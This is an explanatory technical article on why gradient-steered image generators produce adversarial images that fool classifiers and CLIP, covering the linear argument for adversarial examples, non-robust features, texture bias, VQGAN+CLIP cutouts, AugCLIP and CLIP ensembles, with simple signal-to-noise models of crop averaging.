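# Adversarial images in classifier-guided and CLIP-guided image generation

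## How a scorer's gradient steers an image generator, and how it can be fooled

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures. People can steer it toward a particular subject with a second network, a scorer, that measures how well an image matches a label or a piece of text. The usual scorers are image classifiers and CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021 for comparing images with captions. A steering program repeatedly computes the direction of change to the image that would raise the score fastest and moves the generator's output a little that way.

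Often this yields the requested picture. Sometimes, though, the score rises but people don't see the requested content, because the changes are faint perturbations or repeated textures that the scorer responds to. An adversarial image, in this sense, is a generated image that scores high without showing people the content the score should measure. The name comes from older work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong output. Image generation usually involves no attacker, but it can still produce adversarial images because the steering program runs nearly the same computation as an attack.

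### Images, scores and gradients

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a slight change to the image moves the point slightly. Nearly all points in that space look like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

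A classifier turns the point $x$ into one number per class, called a logit and written $z_k(x)$, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The steering score is normally the log-probability $\log p(y \mid x)$ of the target label $y$. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on $y$, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

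CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It consists of two encoders, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the input's content. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, write the CLIP score of a text $T$ and an image $I$ as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I) = \frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\, f_{\text{image}}(I)\rangle}{\|f_{\text{text}}(T)\| \cdot \|f_{\text{image}}(I)\|}$$

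The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both embeddings have length one, the denominator is 1 and the score is their dot product.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For each batch of $N$ pairs, the training program fills an $N \times N$ table with the similarity of every image to every text, then adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own text than to the others, and each text to its own image (see the overview *Generative Models*, 2026). A high CLIP score therefore means only that, among the sort of images people put on the internet, this text would fit this image better than other texts would. The training did not include images that nobody would photograph or draw, and a search that follows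 the gradient can easily reach such images.

The scorer gradient $\nabla_x s(x)$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that one value rises and the rest stay put; together they point in the direction of fastest increase. Backpropagation, the algorithm by which people train neural networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass. Training uses it to change the network's weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the image:

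$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x s(x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Note how little the gradient contains. It records which tiny changes to these pixel values would raise the output of this particular network, and nothing about whether a person would notice them.

### Adversarial examples and the linear argument

Szegedy and co-workers found that image classifiers misclassify inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the differences were too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

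Take a model whose output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixel values, and add a perturbation $\eta$ (here a list of small changes, no longer a step size). The output becomes

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the output increases most when every value with a positive weight is raised by $\epsilon$ and every value with a negative weight is lowered by $\epsilon$, so $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the output is therefore proportional to $n$, even though the change at each pixel stays the same size.

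Some numbers help. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store is 1/255. Let the mean absolute weight be 0.01. For a 224 × 224 colour image the logit rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

In a two-class classifier, that is enough to raise the probability of the wanted class from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent without changing any colour value by more than the smallest storable step. With the same average weight, the score of a 28 × 28 pixel grey image would rise by only 0.03.

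The changes have such a large effect because their signs are coordinated with those of the weights. If the changes had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel. With every weight at 0.01 in size, the logit would then typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why classifiers can handle camera noise well and still fail badly here. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the effect as "accidental steganography", in which the output follows whichever signal best lines up with the weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

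A deep network is not linear, but its gradient supplies the best linear approximation to it at any given image. The fast gradient sign method simply puts that gradient where $w$ stood:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, which is high when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker raises this loss, while someone steering a generator raises the score of the label they want, usually with the plain gradient and over many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their one-step method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A maxout network, a type of deep network that was strong at the time, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Their simplest case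 is perhaps the most relevant to image generation. The error of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent, yet the perturbation, drawn as a picture, looks to people unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The linear argument is less successful as a full theory of deep networks. A piecewise-linear network, which is a common kind, splits the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version generally lie in different regions, and that a line in the sign method's direction crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. So the claim that these networks are "too linear" looks wrong, or at least too simple. Many tiny coordinated changes can still add up, and the sign method still works.

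### Why scorers respond to texture and faint patterns

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are real and help with classification.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an adversary has made the worst allowed small change $\delta$ to every image:

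$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition: it predicts the label on ordinary photographs, and a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards accuracy and so takes in both sorts. (Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, discourages the non-robust ones.)

In the experiment behind this claim, researchers perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reached 63.3 per cent accuracy when the new labels were random,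 compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. Since the visible content of the training images was no guide to their labels, nearly all of this accuracy must have come from the faint patterns added by the perturbations. A scorer that responds to such a pattern for "cat" is therefore responding to real evidence of cats, though people can't see it.

The same account explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, an effect called transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features.

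Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, think this explains only some adversarial examples. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights and use no pattern from the data. They trained further copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting points, then generated some adversarial examples in the usual way and others designed not to transfer to the copies. When they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, the classifier still gave the usual examples the attacker's label 95.1 per cent of the time. It gave the non-transferring examples the attacker's label 3.9 per cent of the time and the original image's label 85.7 per cent of the time.

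Augmentation averaging is a remedy that scores many randomly altered copies of an image and follows the mean gradient. Based on these numbers, it should work well against bugs and much less well against non-robust features. This is an extrapolation, because the attacks in this experiment started from real photographs and were made without accounting for the random alterations.

Texture can also mislead a classifier. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN), a photograph of a cat whose surface they had replaced with elephant skin. It assigned 63.9 per cent probability to "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. They showed 1,280 such mixed images to people and to four networks. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the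 shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time.

Researchers still dispute whether "texture" is the right word. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed away, but only 28 per cent when the image was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled. People kept 76 per cent after the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply that shuffling may just destroy more information than smoothing does. When they compared blurring with geometric distortion at equal levels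 of estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which supports the texture explanation.

This disagreement matters less for steering than it might seem, because both sides describe local features. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into a coarser 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which scrambles the overall outline but keeps most of the parts whole, ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy. A picture could therefore score very well as a dog if it were full of the right bits of fur and ear in no particular arrangement.

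CLIP seems less prone to this. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that CLIP models rely more on shape than classifiers trained by other methods do, and of the networks Burgert and colleagues tested, the CLIP model came closest to the human results. But relying more on shape does not protect a model against faint perturbations. Liu and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to CLIP and easily produced an image that was almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

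A rise in the score for "dog" can therefore accompany different changes in the picture. The picture may look the same as before, with an imperceptible perturbation accounting for the whole gain. It may have visibly changed into a field of fur with no animal in it. Or it may show a dog. The unchanged picture and the field of fur are both adversarial images, but they need different remedies, because a scorer that is insensitive to tiny perturbations can still give fur a high score. A good picture of a dog can also carry a faint pattern that raises its score further.

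### What a generator lets the gradient reach

If the steering program changes pixels directly, the gradient can push the image toward any combination of pixel values. A generator limits which images can result, to a degree that depends on its type.

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, comes from a contest between two networks. The generator makes images from random numbers, while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the generator's training pushes it to defeat the discriminator. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and has no connection with adversarial examples.) After training only the generator $g$ is needed. It maps a latent code $\xi$, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, to an image $g(\xi)$. Steering means searching for the code whose image has the highest score, $\max_\xi s(g(\xi))$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for that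 search:

$$\nabla_\xi \, s(g(\xi)) = J_g(\xi)^\top \, \nabla_x s(x), \qquad x = g(\xi)$$

The matrix $J_g$ gives the response of each pixel value to each entry of the code. The product excludes any part of the pixel gradient that no change to the code can produce. Because the code has 256 entries, at most 256 independent directions remain out of 150,528. If those directions were unrelated to the gradient, only about 4 per cent of its length would remain.

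A GAN learns to vary its images in the ways photographs vary. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that photographs contain non-robust features, a good generator may be able to reproduce them. Unlike the textbook attacker, a steering program also has no limit $\epsilon$ on the total change, so it can take thousands of steps in whatever directions the generator still allows.

A VQGAN (vector-quantised GAN) gives the search more freedom than a GAN with a single code. It represents an image as a grid of vectors, one for each patch, and each vector comes from a learned codebook. A decoder, trained with a discriminator as in a GAN, turns the grid into pixels. The search has many more numbers to adjust and can change one corner of the picture while leaving the others alone. However, the image as a whole is less constrained, because the decoder makes patches look plausible but does not ensure that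 a freely searched grid describes a coherent scene.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion models as a pair of processes. The forward process gradually adds noise to a training image until only noise is left. The clean image is written $x_0$, and the noisy image at stage $t$ is written $x_t$. The network learns to run this process backwards. What it learns can be described as the gradient $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability density of images at noise level $t$. This gradient points from the current noisy image towards more probable ones. It is usually called the score function, or just "the score", but it is unrelated to the score that a classifier or CLIP gives an image.

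Sampling begins with pure noise. At each step, the program moves the noisy image $x_t$ along the score function and mixes in a little fresh noise. Dieleman's *Guidance* (2022) calls this description a bit of a caricature of current practice, but not far off. Steering adds a second push at each step, which in classifier guidance is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class. The guidance scale sets the strength of this push, though papers define the scale differently.

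A diffusion model restricts the image less strictly than a GAN does. A GAN cannot produce an image outside the range of $g$, however strong the scorer's gradient is, but guidance that is strong enough to outweigh the diffusion model's own influence can drive the sampler to improbable images. Noise causes a further difficulty, because most of the images the scorer receives during sampling are noisy, unlike anything an ordinary classifier has trained on. Dieleman adds that even a classifier that copes with noise can be an unreliable guide. Most of the information in an image is irrelevant to its label, so the gradient can point in arbitrary or even adversarial directions.

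### Quality metrics and three checks

Researchers usually compare generators by computing a metric over thousands of images. The two most common metrics both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs.

The Inception score is high when the classifier gives each generated image a confident label and the labels vary across the set:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\right)\right)$$

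Here $p(y)$ is the average prediction over all generated images, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each prediction differs from that average. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1, when every image gets the same prediction, to 1,000, when the classifier is certain about every image and the classes appear equally often.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, brings in real photographs. The researcher passes real and generated images through Inception, takes the activations of a late layer instead of the labels, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set:

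$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and lower is better.

Neither the Inception score nor FID uses human judgment. An image that fools Inception into a confident label raises the Inception score just as a good image would. FID is harder to game because the generated set must match the statistics of real images, but it compares features that a classifier learned, including faint patterns. The risk of misleading scores is greatest when the scorer used for steering is another classifier trained on ImageNet, since it probably shares many of Inception's non-robust features. This concern was one motive for classifier-free guidance, which steers a diffusion model without a separate scorer.

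The simplest way to tell whether a higher score reflects a better image or a fooled scorer is to look at the image. If the score for "cat" has risen but the picture still shows a dog, the scorer has been fooled. However, this check is impractical for thousands of images, people may publish only their favourites, and a viewer cannot see a faint perturbation in a picture that also shows the right content.

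Checking images with a held-out scorer, one that took no part in the steering, does scale. If the steering scorer's output rises sharply while the held-out scorer's barely changes, the gain was probably specific to the steering scorer. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence of a real improvement, because perturbations transfer between networks. The more closely related the scorers are, the weaker that evidence is. A second copy of the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, would catch adversarial bugs but miss most non-robust features. FID and the Inception score are also held-out scorers of a kind when Inception did not do the steering, and they have the same limit.

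The remaining check is human comparison, in which people who do not know how the images were made choose between two of them or say which fits a text better. This comes closest to what the score should measure, but it costs the most. The set-up can also affect the result. In the experiment with the elephant-skinned cat, participants answered by clicking on small silhouette icons of the categories, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that the silhouettes led people to answer by shape.

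## Searching GAN and VQGAN codes with CLIP

For much of 2021, a popular way to make pictures from text was to pair CLIP with an existing generator, with no further training. A program started from a random latent code and adjusted it by gradient ascent over a few hundred steps to raise CLIP's score for how well the image matched the prompt. Ryan Murdock's Big Sleep paired CLIP with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet photographs. Katherine Crowson's VQGAN+CLIP followed in April 2021. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) count more than a dozen commercial apps that offered it and over 10 million uses.

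This kind of search is now rarely used, partly because it was slow. Crowson and colleagues measured about 188 seconds per picture on a V100 graphics card, compared with 16 seconds for minDALL-E, a model trained to turn text into images directly. Diffusion models then replaced it in most uses. It still has minor roles. For example, *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) includes it as an optional editing step, with a penalty that keeps the code near its starting point.

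All these programs search for the latent code $\xi$ whose image has the highest CLIP score for the text $T$:

$$\max_{\xi} \; s_{\text{CLIP}}\left(T, g(\xi)\right)$$

BigGAN's code consists of a random noise vector and a vector that represents an ImageNet class, and the search can change both. The generator is meant to keep the image natural while CLIP makes it relevant to the prompt.

### A dog that scores as a cat

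In December 2021, Liu and colleagues tried to explain why this search so often disappointed. They first demonstrated the sign attack on CLIP, without a generator. The attack made a natural photograph score much higher for a text while leaving it looking almost unchanged. So a high-scoring image that does not fit the text can lie very close to an ordinary photograph, and a search that follows the gradient may well find it.

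The second demonstration searched BigGAN's codes for an image matching the text "A photo of a cat", starting from a code that generates a dog. The optimiser raised the CLIP score, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog.

The failure wasn't due to a limit of the generator, since BigGAN can draw cats and a search with a different score reached one from the same starting dog. The search hadn't stalled either, because the score kept rising. The generator did keep the result a clean picture of an animal, whereas a plain pixel attack on CLIP gives an image that looks like pure noise, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) illustrates. But BigGAN's codes evidently still allow changes that CLIP responds to and people don't.

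The replacement score, which Liu and colleagues call AugCLIP, is the average CLIP score over randomly altered copies $I'$ of the image $I$:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I)}\left[s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I')\right]$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid I)$ is the distribution of altered copies of the image $I$. To make each copy, the program changes the colours at random, shifts the image, resizes it and blanks out a patch.

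With AugCLIP as the objective, the dog quickly turned into a white cat. Liu and colleagues also report that the score resists the sign attack on the photograph. They argue that a perturbation has to fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder than fooling it on one image. The alterations should lower the score of genuine content only a little, because CLIP's training images already varied in colour, viewpoint and position.

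Maximising AugCLIP raised the plain CLIP score by about as much as maximising CLIP directly did, but maximising CLIP did not raise AugCLIP to match. This could be because the plain search found a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. Shifting the image by a few pixels would misalign such a pattern with CLIP's weights, but a cat would still be recognisable. Anyone with a finished picture can therefore test it by scoring it again after random shifts and recolouring. A steep fall suggests that the image is adversarial, but a stable score is less informative, because some misleading features also survive such changes.

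There is very little evidence for all this. The attack was shown on one photograph, and the dog example comes from one search. Liu and colleagues tested the separate augmentations by comparing a set of pictures, and judged that using all four looked best. Many of their other examples are the best of several runs, selected using AugCLIP.

Liu and colleagues do report R-precision for the complete system, FuseDream, on 30,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For each generated image, a network ranks 100 captions, the real prompt and 99 random ones. R-precision is the percentage of images for which the real prompt ranks first. They measured it once with CLIP ranking the captions and once with an older retrieval network that was not used to steer the generation.

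| Images | CLIP as judge (%) | Older retrieval network as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream (256 pixels, $k = 10$) | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5 | 91.9 |

Big Sleep's images score higher than real photographs for matching their captions when CLIP does the scoring, and far lower when the older network does. We would expect this pattern if the images were fooling CLIP. DM-GAN, in the last row, shows the reverse. It is a text-to-image GAN trained to raise the older network's score, and it beats real photographs on that score but falls well behind them on CLIP's. Big Sleep's low score may be partly due to the style of its images, since a network trained on photographs could fail on a strange, painterly picture whose subject a person would recognise.

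FuseDream comes close to real photographs on the older network, but the table has no row for FuseDream without AugCLIP, so it is unclear how much of this is due to AugCLIP. The system also changes how the search begins. It draws 10,000 random codes, keeps the $k$ with the highest AugCLIP scores (at most about 15), and searches over weighted combinations of those. This probably helps against adversarial images too, because nobody has tuned the random samples to fool CLIP, and a better start needs less gradient optimization.

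Big Sleep may also be a poor example of a search without averaging, because it probably averaged over crops already. Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, reports that Murdock traced the discovery of the technique to his experiments with random crops. Images from Liu and colleagues' own naive search, which used plain CLIP, looked even worse than Big Sleep's. The table is good evidence that CLIP is unreliable for evaluating images it has steered, but it only weakly shows how well averaging works.

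### How VQGAN+CLIP uses cutouts

VQGAN+CLIP had been averaging over altered copies for months by then. Its users called these copies "cutouts", meaning random crops that the program keeps. In FuseDream's list of augmentations, a cutout is instead the blanked-out patch. The steps below follow Crowson and colleagues' paper, with some details from *generate.py*, a public program developed from Crowson's code.

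1. CLIP turns the prompt into an embedding. This happens once.
2. The program fills a grid with random entries from VQGAN's codebook. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels the default grid is 32 × 32, and the codebook has 16,384 entries. To edit an existing picture, the user encodes that picture instead.
3. The program replaces every vector in the grid with its nearest codebook entry, and VQGAN's decoder turns the grid into an image. Replacing a vector is a kind of rounding and has no useful gradient, so on the way back the program passes the gradient straight to the unrounded vector.
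4. It cuts squares of random size and position out of the image and shrinks each to 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of the usual CLIP models. It then flips, tilts and recolours the squares, distorts their perspective and adds noise.
5. CLIP embeds every square. The loss for a square is half the squared angle between its embedding and the prompt's, and the program averages the loss over all the squares.
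6. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through CLIP, the distortions and the decoder to the grid. The optimiser updates the grid, and the next round begins with newly drawn squares.

Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds for each picture. Most of the notebooks Sloan looked at used between 32 and 40 cutouts, a number limited mainly by the graphics card's memory. Sloan also relays a simpler reason for cropping, which is that CLIP accepts only small images, so random crops at several scales let it respond to fine detail as well as to the whole scene. For large pictures, this is surely part of the reason for using cutouts, but it can't be the only one, because the newest cropping routine in *generate.py* doesn't crop by default. It makes 32 shrunken copies of the whole picture and varies them with random tilts, perspective changes, colour shifts and erased patches.

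People saw the requested content in the results. Crowson and colleagues asked human raters to score how well images fitted their prompts, from 1 to 5, over 12 prompts. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6 with one unselected image per prompt, while the best of three competing set-ups averaged 3.3 with the best of five images per prompt. Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, and many asked for paintings or drawings, which suits this method. The raters saw no images made without averaging over cutouts, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of the cutouts. The paper's only evidence on that is a set of example pictures made without augmentation, with a single kind, and with all kinds together.

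### Gradient noise or adversarial solutions?

According to Crowson and colleagues, the cutouts help because the gradient from a single image is "quite noisy" and averaging over many altered copies reduces the variance of each update. Liu and colleagues say that averaging blocks adversarial solutions. Frans, Soros and Witkowski had already given this second explanation before FuseDream, in *CLIPDraw* (June 2021), which describes a program that uses CLIP to arrange coloured curves on a blank page. *StyleCLIPDraw* (2022) repeats the explanation. CLIPDraw made recognisable drawings with eight altered copies per step, but without them its drawings scored high and were, in Frans and colleagues' words, "nonsense when viewed by humans".

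A small model helps to compare the two accounts. Take one number in the latent code, and let crop $i$ ask for the change

$$g_i = s + n_i$$

where $s$ is the part of the gradient that all crops share and $n_i$ is specific to that crop. Suppose that $s = 1$ and that $n_i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 4$. A single crop then has a signal-to-noise ratio of $1/4 = 0.25$. If the crop-specific parts are independent, averaging $N$ crops leaves the signal alone and divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$:

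$$\frac{s}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{4}$$

With 64 crops, the ratio is $8/4 = 2$. If the noise follows a bell curve, a step based on one crop moves this number in the right direction about 60 per cent of the time, and a step based on 64 crops does so about 98 per cent of the time. Using 64 crops is realistic, since bfirsh's *vqgan-clip*, a hosted copy of the program, shows a run with 64 cutouts.

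So far this is Crowson and colleagues' account. In a search without random alterations, the gradient isn't noisy in the usual sense, since computing it twice for the same image gives the same answer. But it still contains the part $n$ specific to that image, perhaps 4 in size, and that part stays the same from one step to the next. If we treat the gradient as roughly constant, after 64 steps the search has moved 64 units in the direction that other views would support and 256 units in one that only this exact arrangement of pixels supports. The ratio is still 0.25 and more steps don't improve it, which looks very much like the case of the dog that never became a cat.

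If the program instead uses one new crop at each step, the shared part again adds up to 64 over 64 steps. The crop-specific parts have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about $4 \times \sqrt{64} = 32$. The ratio is 2, the same as with 64 crops in a single step.

The two explanations therefore describe the same term in the gradient. The crop-specific part acts as noise if the program keeps drawing new crops, and as an adversarial direction if it reuses the same view. Liu and colleagues' account fits the dog better, because noise alone would make the search jittery or slow, but here the score climbed without trouble. Crowson and colleagues' account better explains why people used 32 crops. One fresh crop per step would, in principle, average out over time, but large noisy steps can wreck a picture before that happens.

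If this is right, going from no random alterations to a few should matter more than going from a few to many. The limited evidence available is consistent with this. CLIPDraw produced nonsense without altered copies and recognisable drawings with eight. Sloan made the same picture with 30, 20, 10 and 2 cutouts, using one prompt and one random seed. The pictures became fuzzier and more general as the number fell, but Sloan could not say which of the versions with 10 to 30 cutouts was best. A proper test would compare 64 fixed crops, reused at every step, with a single new crop at each step, and score the images from both with a held-out model.

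### What survives the averaging

Averaging removes only what differs between crops. Suppose that CLIP also responds to a misleading feature that is present in every crop, such as a texture spread over the whole picture, and call its pull $b$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s + b + n_i) = s + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

Only the last term shrinks as $N$ grows, so with $b = 2$ the misleading pull is twice the useful one however many crops are averaged. Averaging makes things worse in one respect, because with less noise the search follows the misleading pull more often. It does so in about 69 per cent of steps with one crop, where the noise is twice the size of $b$, and in nearly every step with 64 crops, where $b$ is four times the size of the noise.

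Several oddities of these pictures look like shared features of this kind. Crowson and colleagues found that augmentation made images more coherent but often left patches of unwanted texture. They dealt with those separately, by adding to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the grid's entries:

$$\text{Loss} = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries $z_i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes towards zero the grid entries that contribute little. The evidence that it helps is again a set of pictures.

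Frans and colleagues noticed that CLIPDraw tended to draw words. For "Yeti taking a selfie" it drew letters that resemble "Yeti" in a corner, and for "Hashtag" it wrote the word many times. CLIP learned from internet images, which often contain their own captions, so writing is evidence that an image fits a text. Writing also stays legible when a program crops or tilts the picture. Whether the result counts as an adversarial image depends on what the user wanted, and someone who wanted a picture of a yeti but got the word would probably say it does.

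Repetition is a related problem, and random cropping may encourage it. If a picture shows one sailboat on an open sea, the crops that miss the boat lower the average score. The gradient from those crops then pushes the image towards having a boat there too. Frans and colleagues' prompt for "a realistic painting of a sailboat" produced many sailboats. They got a single boat by also steering away from the phrase "many sailboats", though they report that such negative prompts often had negligible effect. Crowson and colleagues knew that a crop might cut out an important object but found that this caused no trouble in practice. They credit their random tilts and shifts with reducing unwanted duplicates.

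The model above also assumed that the crop-specific parts are independent, and they can't quite be. In a 512-pixel picture the original cropping routine draws squares with sides between 224 and 512 pixels. Two squares of the average size, 368 pixels, share about three-quarters of their area on average. Overlap in area isn't the same as correlation between gradients, because each square lands on CLIP's input grid at a different scale and offset, but some correlation seems unavoidable. If every pair of crops has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average becomes

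$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

and no number of crops can bring it below $\sigma^2\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.1 changes the picture a good deal. The signal-to-noise ratio with 64 crops is then 0.74 instead of 2, and with infinitely many crops it would reach only 0.79. Beyond a few dozen crops, it makes more sense to make the copies differ in new ways than to add more of them. That may be why everyone who compared kinds of augmentation preferred the mixture.

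*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search for images that match a text, with 32 altered views of the image at each step. Judging from example images, ordinary CLIP gave interpretable results, but CLIP models trained on adversarial examples gave better ones, with significantly less high-frequency noise. Presumably the extra noise came from patterns that raise ordinary CLIP's score in most of the 32 views, so averaging over the views would not remove them.

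Averaging over augmented images can also leave a search with almost no gradient. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, used CLIP to guide three-dimensional scenes, with 64 augmented images per step in most experiments. Without augmentation or a loss term that encourages matter to gather inside a sphere, they got floating clouds of incoherent fragments. With augmentation alone, the scene stayed empty and the gradients were close to zero. Objects appeared only after they added the loss term to the augmentation.

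They suspect that augmentation makes the score less continuous, whereas Liu and colleagues think averaging smooths it. Under the model, a simpler reason may be that crops of an almost empty scene have hardly anything in common, so $s$ is near zero, and averaging away the crop-specific parts removes most of what was moving the search.

### Several CLIP models at once

OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes and architectures, and some users steered with more than one at a time. The reasoning is the same as for crops, one level up. Let model $j$ looking at crop $i$ ask for the change

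$$g_{ij} = s + b + m_j + n_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is a quirk of that model which shows up in every crop. Crop averaging can't touch $m_j$, because for a single model it behaves exactly like $b$. Averaging over $M$ models with independent quirks divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$.

Suppose the quirks have standard deviation 2, with $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 4$ for the independent crop noise as before, and leave $b$ aside for now. One model with 64 crops has a total error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.06$, so the ratio of signal to error is 0.49. More crops can raise it to 0.5 at most. Four models with 16 crops each also need 64 evaluations, but their error is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, for a ratio of 0.89. For a fixed number of evaluations, then, using a few models seems better than using more crops with one model, provided that the models all fit in memory, which they often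 didn't. Crowson and colleagues kept their method under 11 gigabytes so that it would run on free hardware, and they mention ensembles only as an extra for people with more resources.

The weak point is the assumption that the models' quirks are independent. OpenAI's CLIP models learned from the same images and captions, so they probably share many non-robust features, which belong to $b$. Written words probably belong to $b$ too, because any model trained on captioned internet images is likely to reward them. An ensemble should work well against adversarial bugs but do little about features that every model learns from the training data.

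Lee and Chang tested this in three dimensions by adding a second CLIP model's similarity to the loss. They conclude that ensembles give sharper objects and can prevent the adversarial results that larger CLIP models produce when used alone. This is limited evidence for the model, since it suggests that the larger CLIP models had weaknesses that the CLIP models paired with them did not share. The papers from this period include no comparable test for BigGAN or VQGAN searches.

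Adding a model to the ensemble also has a cost for detection, because that model can no longer serve as a held-out scorer.

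## Guiding diffusion with a classifier trained on noisy images

The programs in the last section gave CLIP a finished picture at every round and then changed the code behind it. A diffusion model builds one picture over many steps, and a classifier's gradient can adjust each step. Sohl-Dickstein and co-workers described this idea in 2015, and Song and co-workers later used it to generate small CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied it to ImageNet at sizes up to 512 × 512 pixels. They wanted a control that GANs already had, which trades some variety across a set of pictures for better individual ones.

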